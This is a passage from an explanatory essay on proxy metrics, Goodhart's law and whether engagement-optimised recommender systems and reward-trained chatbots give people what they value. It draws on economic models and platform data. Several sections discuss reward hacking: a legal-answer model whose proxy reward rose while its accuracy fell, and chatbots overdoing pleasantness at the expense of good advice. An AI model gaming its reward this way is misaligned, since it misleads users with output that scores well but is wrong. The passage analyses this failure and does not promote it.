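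The clicks need nine times as many observations as the survey, since a rise from 10% to 10.1% is only about 0.003 standard deviations. The survey is at a disadvantage in this example only because each answer is so much harder to get.

The effects of feed ranking changes on well-being are hard to detect because they are small. Cunningham and colleagues put effects on well-being and similarly broad outcomes at typically below 0.05 SD. By comparison, four weeks without Facebook raised well-being by 0.09 SD in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, an effect that a test can detect with only about 2,000 people in each arm. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare users who had received a large set of ranking changes with users who had gone without them for six months, and found no difference in well-being. If the two groups were the same size, the survey had an 80% chance of detecting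 an effect of about 0.018 SD and could easily have missed a smaller one. Unsurprisingly, platforms report that such surveys are too noisy for everyday decisions.

Effects too small to detect one at a time may still matter together. If twenty changes each lowered well-being by 0.01 SD and the effects simply added up, the total would be 0.2 SD, about twice what people gained from a month without Facebook. A company that tested each change separately would need 160,000 answers per arm for each test. If it instead withheld all twenty changes from one group of users, it could detect the total effect with about 400 answers per arm. So these effects are hard to detect partly because companies usually judge each change separately and quickly.

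### When the worse measure gives the better estimate

A statistician could defend the easy signal even while admitting that it is wrong. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a company wants to estimate average well-being and has two ways to do it. The easy signal comes from logs so large that it has almost no noise, but it has an unknown error, typically of 0.05 SD, because clicks and well-being are different things. A survey has no bias, but with n answers it has a variance of 1/n. The usual yardstick is expected squared error, which combines both faults:

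Easy signal: 0.05² = 0.0025

Survey: 1/n

With 100 answers, the survey's expected squared error is 0.01, four times that of the easy signal. The two errors are equal at 400 answers, and above that the survey is more accurate. With 10,000 answers, its typical error is 0.01 SD, a fifth of the easy signal's.

Relying on the easy signal can therefore be rational, even for a company that cares only about its users' welfare. If it has 150 survey answers and must pick one source, it should pick the logs. I wouldn't call that measurability bias, because the company has no better measure available. But collecting more logs, even another billion clicks, would only reduce noise that is already negligible and leave the easy signal's 0.05 SD error unchanged. The danger is that the easy signal will look more trustworthy than the survey, because the margin of error on a company's dashboard normally reflects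 noise but not bias.

The figure of 400 depends on the error I assumed. If the easy signal were typically off by only 0.005 SD, the survey would need 40,000 answers to match it. I also kept the error fixed, although some theorems show how optimising hard for a proxy can make it a worse guide.

A company that has both sources should normally combine them. If their errors are unrelated, the best average in this illustration weights them equally at 400 survey answers and gives the survey 96% of the weight at 10,000. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) works out a more realistic version for Netflix, using 15 A/B tests with 50 treatment arms. The two metrics are clicks and plays. Plays come later and are more closely tied to long-term engagement. About 60% of the arms had a statistically significant effect on clicks, but only about 25% had one on plays. Chou compares the spread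 of effects with the noise in each test and finds clicks about six times as sensitive as plays.

Chou calculates that a company should rely on clicks alone when a test has fewer than about 2 million people per arm. It should weight clicks and plays about equally at 5 million, the median size, and put about 90% of the weight on plays at 25 million. Clicks alone would have been a better guide than plays alone at every size in the data. Both measures record behaviour, so the case shows how a sensible company trades accuracy for sensitivity, but not how well either measure tracks welfare.

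Chou also simulated changes that had no effect on the outcome the company wanted to improve. A rule based on the proxy alone approved more of these useless changes as the experiments grew, unless the proxy tracked the outcome perfectly. Larger samples gave more certainty about effects on the proxy, and under the rule this counted as certainty about the outcome. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) reports that the more sensitive a proxy is in the short term, the less well it detects movements in the long-term goal. If that is generally true, companies that want quick answers will tend to end up with the most biased proxies.

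Netflix could estimate the right weights because it had recorded clicks and plays in the same experiments. A company that has never measured well-being alongside clicks cannot tell whether its error is 0.005 SD or 0.5 SD, or whether it has enough survey answers to prefer the survey. Collecting more clicks will not help it find out.

### What employees do when only some of their work counts

A small company has a good excuse in the arithmetic, but a platform with billions of users has less of one, because it could run a large survey once or twice a year. Part of the explanation may be how companies reward the people who build their products.

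Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Their opening example is a proposal to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking and drill the basic skills that standardised tests cover.

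In the model, a worker's wage is a fixed amount plus a bonus rate times measured performance. Workers will do some work without a bonus, because they don't dislike all work. In the simplest case, they care about their total effort but not how they divide it. Suppose a teacher is content to work forty hours a week for a fixed salary, and her school asks her to spend twenty on tested skills and twenty on curiosity. Skills and curiosity are each of little use without the other, so suppose her pupils' benefit is the product of the hours spent on each, 20 × 20 = 400. The school then adds a bonus for test scores. Because only the hours on tested skills now earn her a bonus, she moves all her time to them and works fifty hours. Her pupils' benefit falls to 50 × 0 = 0.

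My numbers are extreme, but Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a similar general result for a building contractor. If the contractor's unmeasured work, such as attention to detail, is essential to the job, the best contract of this form pays a fixed wage with no bonus for what the customer can measure. This holds even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

When the tasks compete less completely, some bonus may be worthwhile. For a worker who doesn't mind risk and does some of both tasks, the best rate is

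α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. C₁₂ / C₂₂, which comes from the worker's cost of effort, is the amount of unmeasured effort she drops for each extra unit of measured effort. If both tasks are worth 1 and each extra hour on tests takes half an hour from teaching curiosity, the best bonus rate is 0.5. If curiosity is worth 3, the rate is −0.5, so the school should penalise high test scores. But if teaching one makes it easier to teach the other, C₁₂ is negative and the school should pay a bonus above 1, so a strong reward for the measured task is harmful only when the tasks compete.

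Engineers who work on a feed are in a similar position to the teacher. If managers judge a team by how many more daily users it brings in, an engineer who works on a well-being survey for a month has less time to raise that number. The model therefore predicts that engineers will neglect well-being, but I know of no direct evidence on how they divide their time. The explanation is also incomplete, because a company may reward growth in daily users for the money they bring in. Its engineers would then neglect well-being even if it were easy to measure.

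Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest another remedy, which is to give one worker the easily measured tasks and another the rest. A platform could make a separate team responsible for well-being and judge it less by numbers. But both teams would still be changing the same feed, and someone would have to settle their disagreements, probably with an A/B test.

### Is a model like a worker?

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies the same reasoning to the rewards that designers give AI systems. The designer of a self-driving car can reward it for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but would find it hard to reward it for accommodating other drivers. A weaker reward for speed might then produce better driving, and sometimes the designer should leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward. Facebook did something similar in 2021, when it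 stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts.

The analogy holds where a system has limited room, so that more of one quality means less of another. Only one post can go at the top of Ruth's feed. A chatbot could hardly give her both the wholehearted agreement she wanted and a fair account of her sister's side. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, express this as a formula. A quality that the developer's evaluation covers gets an effective weight of λr + (1 − λ)w, where w is its true importance, r is its weight in the evaluation, and λ is the extent to which the evaluation drives the system's behaviour. A quality that the evaluation misses gets only (1 − λ)w.

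Suppose pleasantness and good advice each have a true importance of 1, the reward model gives pleasantness a weight of 1 and good advice a weight of 0, and λ is 0.8. The effective weights are then 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 for pleasantness and 0.2 for good advice. If quality rises with the square root of effort, 96% of the effort goes into pleasantness, although an even split would be best.

Wang and Huang call this kind of distortion inevitable, but that conclusion follows almost directly from their assumption that the qualities share a fixed budget. They accept that the loss shrinks when effort on a measured quality also improves an unmeasured one. Removing the distortion would require evaluating every quality and weighting each in proportion to its true importance. Their proof can't establish whether engagement and welfare compete for the same space on a feed, which is an empirical question.

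The analogy between employing workers and training models is imperfect in several ways. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that workers have aims of their own, whereas a designer sets an AI system's goal. An employer who ties pay to a noisy measure also makes the worker's income risky and has to compensate her for it. A developer doesn't have to compensate a model for that risk, and only needs to collect enough extra data to average the noise out. A noisy but unbiased survey should therefore be more useful for training a model than for setting a worker's bonus.

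Weak rewards may work less well on models than on workers. A teacher on a fixed salary still teaches, because she is willing to do a decent job without a bonus. But if developers take the reward away from a recommender that has only learned to predict clicks, it has nothing left to rank by. A chatbot is more like the teacher, since it can already write sensible answers before RLHF, and the usual penalty for differing too much from the starting model limits how much the reward can change it. Workers also fill gaps in their instructions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker paid to carry boxes across a room with a vase in the way. She walks around the vase even though her contract doesn't mention it, while a robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks it over.

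Unlike employers, developers have a reward model they can inspect. Wang and Huang propose calculating how strongly it responds to each quality and comparing that with the quality's true importance, to predict before release which qualities a system will overdo. But developers would have to get the true importance from experts or user studies. If nobody knows how much good advice contributes to users' welfare, inspecting the reward model will not reveal it.

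A developer can sometimes improve an outcome without measuring it. In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) model a platform that shows a user two items at a time and observes which one she picks, if either, but not how much she benefits. Popular items are mildly good for everyone. Niche items are worth nothing on average, but a few people love them. For example, a niche item might be worth 9 to one person in ten and −1 to everyone else. The log counts a pick once whether it was worth 1 or 9, so if fans are rare enough, the platform gets the most engagement by always showing popular items. If it instead offers one item of each kind for a while and then follows the user's choices, it can greatly increase the benefit to users while losing very little engagement. The platform still learns only from choices, and the model assumes that people choose what is best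 for them, apart from random error. That assumption may fit how Ruth found the repair video, but it is less convincing for her thirty-first clip.

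## When does maximising behaviour fail to give people what they value?

A company that trains on clicks because they are plentiful does no harm if the items people click most are also the ones that do them most good, but the training itself can separate the two. This is the idea behind Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less trustworthy once people treat it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the original point about monetary policy in 1975, when he observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government uses it for control.

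Watch time can become a worse guide to value when a recommender searches millions of videos for the longest predicted watch time. The search will find some videos that are very good and others that hold attention for a different reason. The second kind may have been too rare to matter among the videos people happened to see last year, so watch time might still be a decent guide to value for those.

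*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that a model trained to answer legal questions became less accurate as its proxy reward rose. Between the 15th and 45th training steps, the reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, the model's answers were longer and had more citations and legal jargon, and its accuracy on a larger test set had dropped by 43 percentage points.

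Goodhart's law is only a tendency, though, and an imperfect proxy need not do any damage. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample. A proxy that overstates the value of everything by the same amount still ranks everything correctly.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, treat the proxy as the goal plus an error, and examine how the goal changes as items are selected for higher proxy scores. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more, stricter selection keeps improving the goal. For example, if the two are independent and the goal has twice the error's variance, each extra point on the proxy adds about two-thirds of a point of real value. In another case, extreme errors are far more common than extreme value, and the largest errors tend to fall on the least valuable items,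 so stricter selection drives the goal towards its minimum.

A good correlation between clicks and value across all items is only weak evidence that a recommender serves people well, because it shows them the items ranked highest. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a chatbot that has three possible answers. It gives two of them 49% of the time each, and the reward ranks those two correctly. It gives the worst answer only 2% of the time, but the reward wrongly favours a feature of that answer and so scores it highest. The reward looks accurate on the chatbot's usual answers, but training on it makes the worst answer common. Conversely, *Chasing the Tail* (2025) finds that a reward which ranks only the best 10% or so of answers correctly can train a model almost as well as a perfect one.

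Why might engagement overstate value most at the top of the ranking? Three models of recommendation give different reasons.

### An impulsive user and a well-meaning platform

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) opens with a party host who sees that you have absent-mindedly finished a bowl of potato chips, concludes that you love them, and refills the bowl. The host means well but makes things worse. The platform in the paper's model is in a similar position. It aims only to benefit its users, not to make a profit, but it can observe only how long they stay.

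Each user has a reflective self, whose preferences count as her real ones, and an impulsive self. Four numbers describe her visit:

- v is the average value of a clip to her reflective self.
- W is what she would have gained by spending that time on something else.
- q is the chance, after each clip, that her reflective self still wants another. The authors call this the content's span.
- p is the chance that a clip appeals to her impulsive self, in which case she goes on to the next one without deciding to. They call this moreishness.

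Her reflective self wants 1 + q + q² + … clips on average, which adds up to 1/(1 − q), and gains v − W from each. Once she has had enough, she can leave only when a clip fails to hook her. She therefore watches another p + p² + … clips, or p/(1 − p), and loses W on each. Adding the two parts of the visit together gives:

Expected clips watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

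If the net benefit would be negative, her reflective self foresees this and she doesn't open the app.

Suppose a clip is worth 4 to Ruth, her time is worth 1, and q is 0.9, so she wants ten clips. The table shows what happens as the platform moves to more moreish clips of the same value.

| Moreishness (p) | Clips watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1/2 | 11 | 29 |
| 9/10 | 19 | 21 |
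| 21/22 | 31 | 9 |
| 30/31 | 40 | 0 |
| Above 30/31 | 0 | 0 |

The platform records only the middle column, which looks like steady progress until Ruth quits. Longer sessions could also mean that the clips had improved. If p were 0 and Ruth really wanted thirty-one clips, she would watch thirty-one and gain 93. The platform would record the same session length as it did when she gained 9.

Clips that grab people may also be more enjoyable, so moreishness isn't always bad. Suppose a clip's value rises from 4 towards 5 as p rises from 0 towards 1. Ruth's benefit then climbs from 30 to a peak of about 35, when p is roughly 0.68 and she watches about twelve clips. A platform that maximises engagement keeps raising p until she watches about fifty clips and gains nothing.

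Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the content that maximises engagement is worse for the user than the best available content, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value. The longer span can harm even someone with no impulsive self. Suppose Ruth wants to fix a chain, and each repair video she watches takes time worth 1 to her. If one excellent video is worth 10, she gains 9. If the app instead offers mediocre videos worth 2 each and she needs five, she gains only 5 but watches five times as many.

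They also prove that maximising engagement is nearly harmless when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. If p never exceeds α and every option's value is within β of some typical value v₀, the user loses at most

2β × (clips watched under the best option) + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

With a typical value of 4, a β of 0.1, an α of 0.1 and ten clips under the best option, Ruth loses at most about 2.5 out of a benefit of roughly 30. If α is 0.9, the bound rises to about 39, which is too high to guarantee anything. A poster for the paper suggests calculus tutorials as a subject where the most viewed item may well be the best, and clickbait as one where it isn't.

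The model depends on treating the reflective self as the real one, which assumes an answer to the question Ruth's conflicting choices at lunchtime and ten o'clock left open. It also requires that she can accurately forecast what a visit will be worth and that watching clips doesn't form a habit. Assuming accurate forecasts favours the platform, because somebody who underestimated the pull of the clips would keep coming back after her net benefit had fallen below zero. The argument extends beyond video. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) uses a similar two-self model and points out that the algorithm could equally be a language model that maximises human approval.

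### Tastes that the platform never discovers

The users in Besbes and colleagues' model of popular and niche items have no impulsive self, but engagement still misleads because it ignores how much each pick was worth. In the version that the authors solve exactly, a popular item is worth V to everyone. A niche item is worth (1 − f)/f to a fraction f of users, its fans, and −1 to everybody else. If a platform offers two items worth a and b, the chance that the user picks either one is

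(eᵃ + eᵇ) / (1 + eᵃ + eᵇ)

With V set to 1, a user who sees two popular items picks one 84% of the time, while a non-fan who sees one item of each kind picks something only 76% of the time. When fans are rare enough, the picks lost from non-fans outweigh the extra picks fans would make, so a platform that maximises engagement never identifies the fans.

A platform that offers one of each until a user's choices suggest she isn't a fan loses some engagement, and how much depends on how far ahead it looks. If it considers only the current visit, the mixture reduces engagement by 10.6% and raises average benefit by 29.3%. If it gives each visit 99% of the weight of the one before, engagement falls by only 0.12% and average benefit rises by 53.4%.

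These figures describe the limit as fans become extremely rare and their benefit grows without bound, so they are less impressive than they look. If one user in a thousand is a fan, a niche item is worth 999 to her, while a popular one is worth 1. These few fans account for the entire average gain, and everyone else loses slightly while the platform tests them.

The conflict also depends on fans being rare. Under the model's formulas, with V at 1 and the same 99% weighting, the mixture also produces more engagement once fans are more common than about one in 160. Fans who find what they love pick something on nearly every visit, which soon makes up for the engagement lost while finding them. A patient platform that cared only about engagement would therefore experiment unless hardly anybody had unusual tastes. In the paper's simulations with a wider range of tastes, the conflict likewise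 appeared when few people put a positive value on niche items.

A Netflix experiment partly tests whether maximising engagement gives people what they value. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), all Netflix employees at the time of the project, analysed the experiment, which covered 8.5 million subscribers over 60 days in 2025. One group kept an old version of the recommender while the other received every update. The updates were meant to increase engagement, but they also moved plays away from the most popular 5% of titles. With the updates, viewing hours rose by 0.37% and people gave 0.57% more positive thumbs ratings.

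So training on engagement does not always push a recommender towards hits. But most of the plays moved to moderately popular titles, and the least popular half of the catalogue hardly gained, so viewers with very rare tastes may still be missing out. The average title was about as good a match as before, judging by watch time and ratings. An earlier Netflix study, *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), draws no precise conclusions about welfare from gains in engagement, because different causes of those gains would have different implications for viewers.

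Kleinberg and colleagues are less optimistic about offering people a choice. In an earlier version of their paper, they model a platform that decides how many options to show a user after each clip. Each extra option makes her more likely to find something she values, but also more likely to keep watching on impulse. The number of options that maximises engagement is usually higher than the number that is best for her, though they construct a case where it is lower.

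### Goods left out of the reward

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the failure without relying on psychology. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but an AI system's reward includes only some of them. Their example is a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designers reward only the first two, because diversity is costly to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure.

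The total value is the sum of the four attributes. People's attention and screen space are limited, so the four attributes' squares can sum to at most 100. Suppose the recommender starts with the rewarded attributes at 1 each and the omitted ones at 7 each, and no attribute can fall below zero.

| Each rewarded attribute | Each omitted attribute | Reward | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
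| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimisation helps at first because the rewarded attributes are scarce. It then does harm, and the last step is the worst trade-off, reducing total value by 1.86 while raising reward by 0.14. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes how Gao and colleagues studied a similar rise and fall in 2023, when they optimised against a reward model.

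Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles into a stable state, every attribute omitted from its reward ends up at its minimum. If any of that attribute remained, the system could trade it for a little more of something rewarded. They also show that any incomplete reward eventually pushes people's welfare below any given level if pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

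This conclusion depends on several assumptions. The first is that every attribute uses up the shared resource, so that once it runs out, more of one attribute always means less of another. If an app that was good for people also kept them coming back, rewarding return visits might protect their well-being. The system also has to keep optimising to the limit, whereas a real company may stop at the second row of the table. Finally, the losses are unbounded only if nothing stops the omitted attributes from falling. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the fall is limited because users leave when a visit is no longer worth their while.

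One remedy is to forbid the system from changing anything that the reward omits, so that any gain in reward is a real gain. Another is to keep updating the reward to cover whatever people currently care about most, relative to the resources needed to provide it. In the table, this means rewarding revenue and engagement quality at the start and stopping when all four attributes reach 5. Updating works only if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often people update the reward. If the assumptions of both remedies hold, the paper shows that the system can reach the best possible outcome.

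Either remedy requires someone to track the omitted attributes, which may be the ones nobody could measure to begin with. An occasional measurement might be enough for an update, though, and takes much less work than measuring every click. For chatbots, the closest equivalent is retraining the reward model on new human feedback. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that this slows the divergence between the reward and real quality, but that each round helps less than the one before. New ratings of the same kind would also tend to miss whatever the old ones missed.

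### What data could check

In all three models, a platform that has pushed engagement as far as it can could make users better off by accepting less of it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, like Besbes and colleagues, predict that it would need to give up very little engagement to do so. A company could test this by randomly assigning some users to a feed with slightly lower predicted engagement, then asking both groups how satisfied they were. If Besbes and colleagues are right, a few people will gain a great deal and most will hardly notice, so the company should look at more than the average.

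The company could also ask people about their visits and compare the answers with how long they stayed. Kleinberg and colleagues show that once sessions are long enough, their value falls with length if p is greater than q and rises with length if q is greater than p. With the numbers that gave Ruth an average of 31 clips, her benefit would be highest in sessions of about 28 clips and close to zero in sessions of 60.

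Behaviour alone would provide some evidence of moreishness. Sessions might get longer while fewer people opened the app, or a reminder to take a break might cause many users to leave immediately. A break should make little difference to someone who still wants to watch.

Applying Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model to a product requires measuring qualities that the company doesn't reward, before and after a long period of optimisation. A single test is not enough, because in both their model and Kleinberg and colleagues', engagement and value can rise together at first. If the unrewarded qualities held steady for years while engagement grew, and people were also more satisfied after longer sessions, engagement would be a good target for that product, even if the company had chosen it only because it was easy to record.

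## What have recommender systems been trained to maximise, and do users value the result?

Large platforms have changed what their recommenders maximise several times, and we know some of the results from the companies, leaked documents and outside researchers. The record is incomplete, but we can use it to check the models' prediction that engagement and value to users diverge. It also shows what companies did with signals that were harder to collect.

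### From clicks to conversations

YouTube at first favoured videos that people were likely to click. This rewarded a good title and thumbnail whatever the video was like, so in 2012 the company switched to a combination of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell for a while, but in the long run more people kept coming back, according to a YouTube account that Cunningham and colleagues cite in their report on the workshop with seven platforms. Watch time was a better signal than clicks and about as easy to measure, since it also came directly from the logs.

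Social networks made a bigger change when they switched from showing the newest posts first to ranking posts by predicted engagement. Instagram and Twitter did this in 2016 and Reddit in 2021. The change succeeded by the companies' own measures. Twitter kept some users on a chronological feed for years, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day. When Facebook gave some users a mostly chronological feed, their time on the site had dropped by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended.

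In January 2018 Facebook adopted a target called "meaningful social interactions". Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said the change would be good for people's well-being because they benefit more from contact with friends and family than from passive watching. But according to internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021, the ranking formula measured these interactions by giving one point for a like, five for a reaction or a plain reshare, and thirty for a substantial comment. Ruth's angry comment about the planning dispute would have added to the total, as a kind one would.

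Facebook announced a goal that concerned welfare but used a tally of logged actions in its place. Measurability bias would explain this, but so might the company's worry about a decline in comments and posts, which the same newspaper reported. If Facebook wanted more comments for their own sake, the formula measured what it wanted.

Twitter's formula, which the company published in 2023, was similar. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* calls this the first such release by a major social media platform. A predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like, and a reply that the post's author then engaged with counted 150 times as much, according to an early analysis cited in Bekavac and Mayer's *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026). Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, found the emphasis on replies very similar to Facebook's,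 as quoted in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics.

All these targets came from logs. In 2019, YouTube's engineers described a ranking system that also predicts how viewers would answer a satisfaction survey and uses those predictions alongside clicks and watch time. At the workshop, five of the seven platforms said they were already using surveys about individual items.

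### What feeds rank by in 2026

X still ranks its main feed by predicted behaviour. Bekavac and Mayer audited the code that the company released in 2025 and found 13 places where the running system depended on something missing from the release. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. X filled some of the gaps on 13 August 2026 by publishing its working weights, as Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported. (The title means "Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like".)

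According to JOPR, the model now makes about sixty predictions for each post. Time spent looking at a post has a low weight, so 125 seconds add as much to the score as a like that is certain to happen. Replies between people who follow each other have four times the usual weight. The code also reserves a place in the feed for a survey, but the predictions JOPR describes are all about behaviour.

Rewarding replies encourages people to write posts just to get them, and X seems to have noticed. Mick reports that X now labels posts that push people to reply, share or click, and that, according to X's description of the reply label, predicted replies no longer count towards the ranking of posts that carry it. He could not confirm that X had switched this on. If it has, X is still trying to increase replies but is trying to exclude the worst ones.

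Meta's *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) describes how Facebook combines predictions based on behaviour with predictions based on surveys. Likes give the company billions of training examples, but Meta has found that people sometimes like a post and then ask to see fewer similar posts. At Pinterest, Kapil, Giemza and colleagues have trained ranking models with survey answers to correct for biases in engagement data.

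The most detailed recent account is Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), which covers Facebook's feed of short videos. Meta asks randomly chosen viewers, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", and collects thousands of answers a day on a scale from 1 to 5. It checked its earlier rules for guessing people's interests against these answers and found that only 48.3% of the videos the rules picked were matches. A model trained on the answers raised that share to 63.2%. The model also identified 66.1% of the videos that people said matched their interests, up from 45.4% with the old rules.

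Meta then tested the new model on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The old feed had therefore been falling short by users' own ratings, and Meta could improve it without losing engagement. This is evidence against the idea that engagement and stated preference must conflict. Meta also made some effort to collect survey ratings, which are harder to gather than engagement data.

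However, predicted survey answers are only one input among many, and a high one gives a video only a "modest boost". The model that predicts them relies largely on the main system's existing predictions of behaviour, so in practice the company uses a small number of answers to interpret its behavioural logs. Matching someone's interests is also different from improving their welfare. Ruth might truthfully have given most of her funny clips a 4 and still have wished at half past eleven that she had gone to bed.

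### Surveys that have to predict behaviour

In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers brings people back more often. Several platforms reported that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but others did not. Meta's researchers have since published some evidence and described how they chose between survey questions.

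In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues compared three survey questions about a video users had just seen in their feed: whether it was worth their time, how well it matched their interests, and how likely they were to return to the platform to view more posts like it. They collected about 60,000 to 75,000 answers to each question across 18 countries and tested whether the answers helped a model predict who would return the next day. Without survey answers, the model was right 78% of the time. Adding the question about returning raised this to 83%, while the other two made no significant difference.

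The company then ranked videos partly by predicted answers to the winning question. Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, reported content fell by 1.4% and taps on "not interested" fell by 2.6%.

The question that most directly asked users to judge the video was not selected because the answers did not help predict whether they would visit the next day. Ruth could easily say that her thirty-first clip was not worth her time and that she would very likely be back for more. Her first answer assesses the clip, but her second forecasts her own behaviour, so a company that trains on the second is still pursuing revealed preference, even though it used a survey. Bakhshi and colleagues accept that next-day visits and a two-week test cannot establish longer-run value to users.

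Their test may not pick the best question even for a company that cares only about retention. Knowing whether a video matched somebody's interests did not help predict their next visit, yet Meta reports that ranking Reels by predicted interest improved retention. An answer that doesn't help predict who will return can still help find videos that make more people return. "Worth your time" might do better in a ranking experiment than it did in their test.

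There is a reasonable case for judging recommender systems by retention. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so return visits contain information about value that session length doesn't. Some evidence from real feeds supports this. Facebook once removed several quality scores, which are meant to identify good or bad content, from the ranking formula for a random group of users. The scores that mattered most had been demoting clickbait and pages that exist mainly to show advertisements. After a month, the group was more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, it was less active than everyone else. Similarly, when YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time fell only briefly.

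In both cases people's behaviour eventually favoured the better content, so a company could justify demoting clickbait by running a longer experiment than usual, without measuring well-being. But retention looks the same whether someone returns because the app is good for her, out of habit, or because all her friends are there. A company measuring only retention could not have distinguished the students who would have paid to get everyone off TikTok from satisfied customers.

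### Quality scores, dislikes and well-being

Most large platforms give weight to quality scores, which may come from paid raters, classifiers trained on labelled examples or simple rules. Many people at the workshop had found that posts with higher predicted engagement tended to score worse on quality. Facebook asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world. Among the posts that reached the most people, especially the top 1% or 2%, "good" answers were less common than average and "bad" ones more common. This is what we would expect if engagement overstates value most at the top of the ranking. Zuckerberg similarly wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content as it gets closer to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it.

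Survey answers of this kind reflect the company's choice of question as well as what users want. They change a good deal with the wording, and users answer "Do you like this post?" differently from "Is this post good for the world?" Workshop participants pointed out that staff can try different wordings until they find an innocuous question that justifies demoting content they already wanted to demote. Former Facebook employees have said the company chose "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

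Platforms can also learn what people don't want from taps on "see less" or on the X in the corner of a post. These taps are easy to store but rare. A Facebook analysis from 2022 found that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Even so, when the company used this feedback to predict dislikes and ranked posts by the predictions, the feed moved closer to what people said they valued. "Worth your time" answers improved by 3.3%, and the prevalence of viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%.

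Attempts to move beyond users' opinions of posts to how they feel in general have mostly produced effects too small to detect. In a 2018 test, the "meaningful social interactions" changes raised the number of Facebook users reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%, but the changes made no detectable difference to well-being in the company's survey of 100,000 people. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, 2% fewer people reported comparing themselves unfavourably with others, but measures of general well-being did not change. One Facebook document from 2020 described measures of sentiment towards the company and its products as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

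One platform advised at the workshop that "a narrow scope works". A platform can reduce unwanted messages from strangers to teenagers, and see the reduction in a survey, without being able to show that the teenagers' lives have improved.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Outside researchers can ask the simpler question of whether people want the posts an engagement algorithm picks for them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and reported what emotions each one expressed, how it made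 them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

The table shows the difference between the algorithm's selection and the newest tweets. A positive number means the algorithm's selection has more of the quality.

| Outcome | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
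| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices to the chronological set. The difference of 0.06 SD would move a tweet from the middle of the chronological set to about the 52nd percentile. For political tweets, people preferred the chronological set. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site, so higher engagement went with lower stated preference for political tweets and only slightly higher stated preference for other tweets.

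The researchers had expected readers of the algorithm's selection to feel happier and less angry, since companies test whether their feeds bring people back. Readers did feel happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. A study from August 2026 likewise found that X's algorithm prioritises ragebait, with a larger effect on Democrats (Bonk, 2026, *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*).

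There are some reasons for caution. The participants came from an online crowd-working site and were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole. They judged about twenty tweets in a row, which is not how people normally read a feed. The chronological set was also a demanding comparison, because participants had already chosen to follow the accounts in it.

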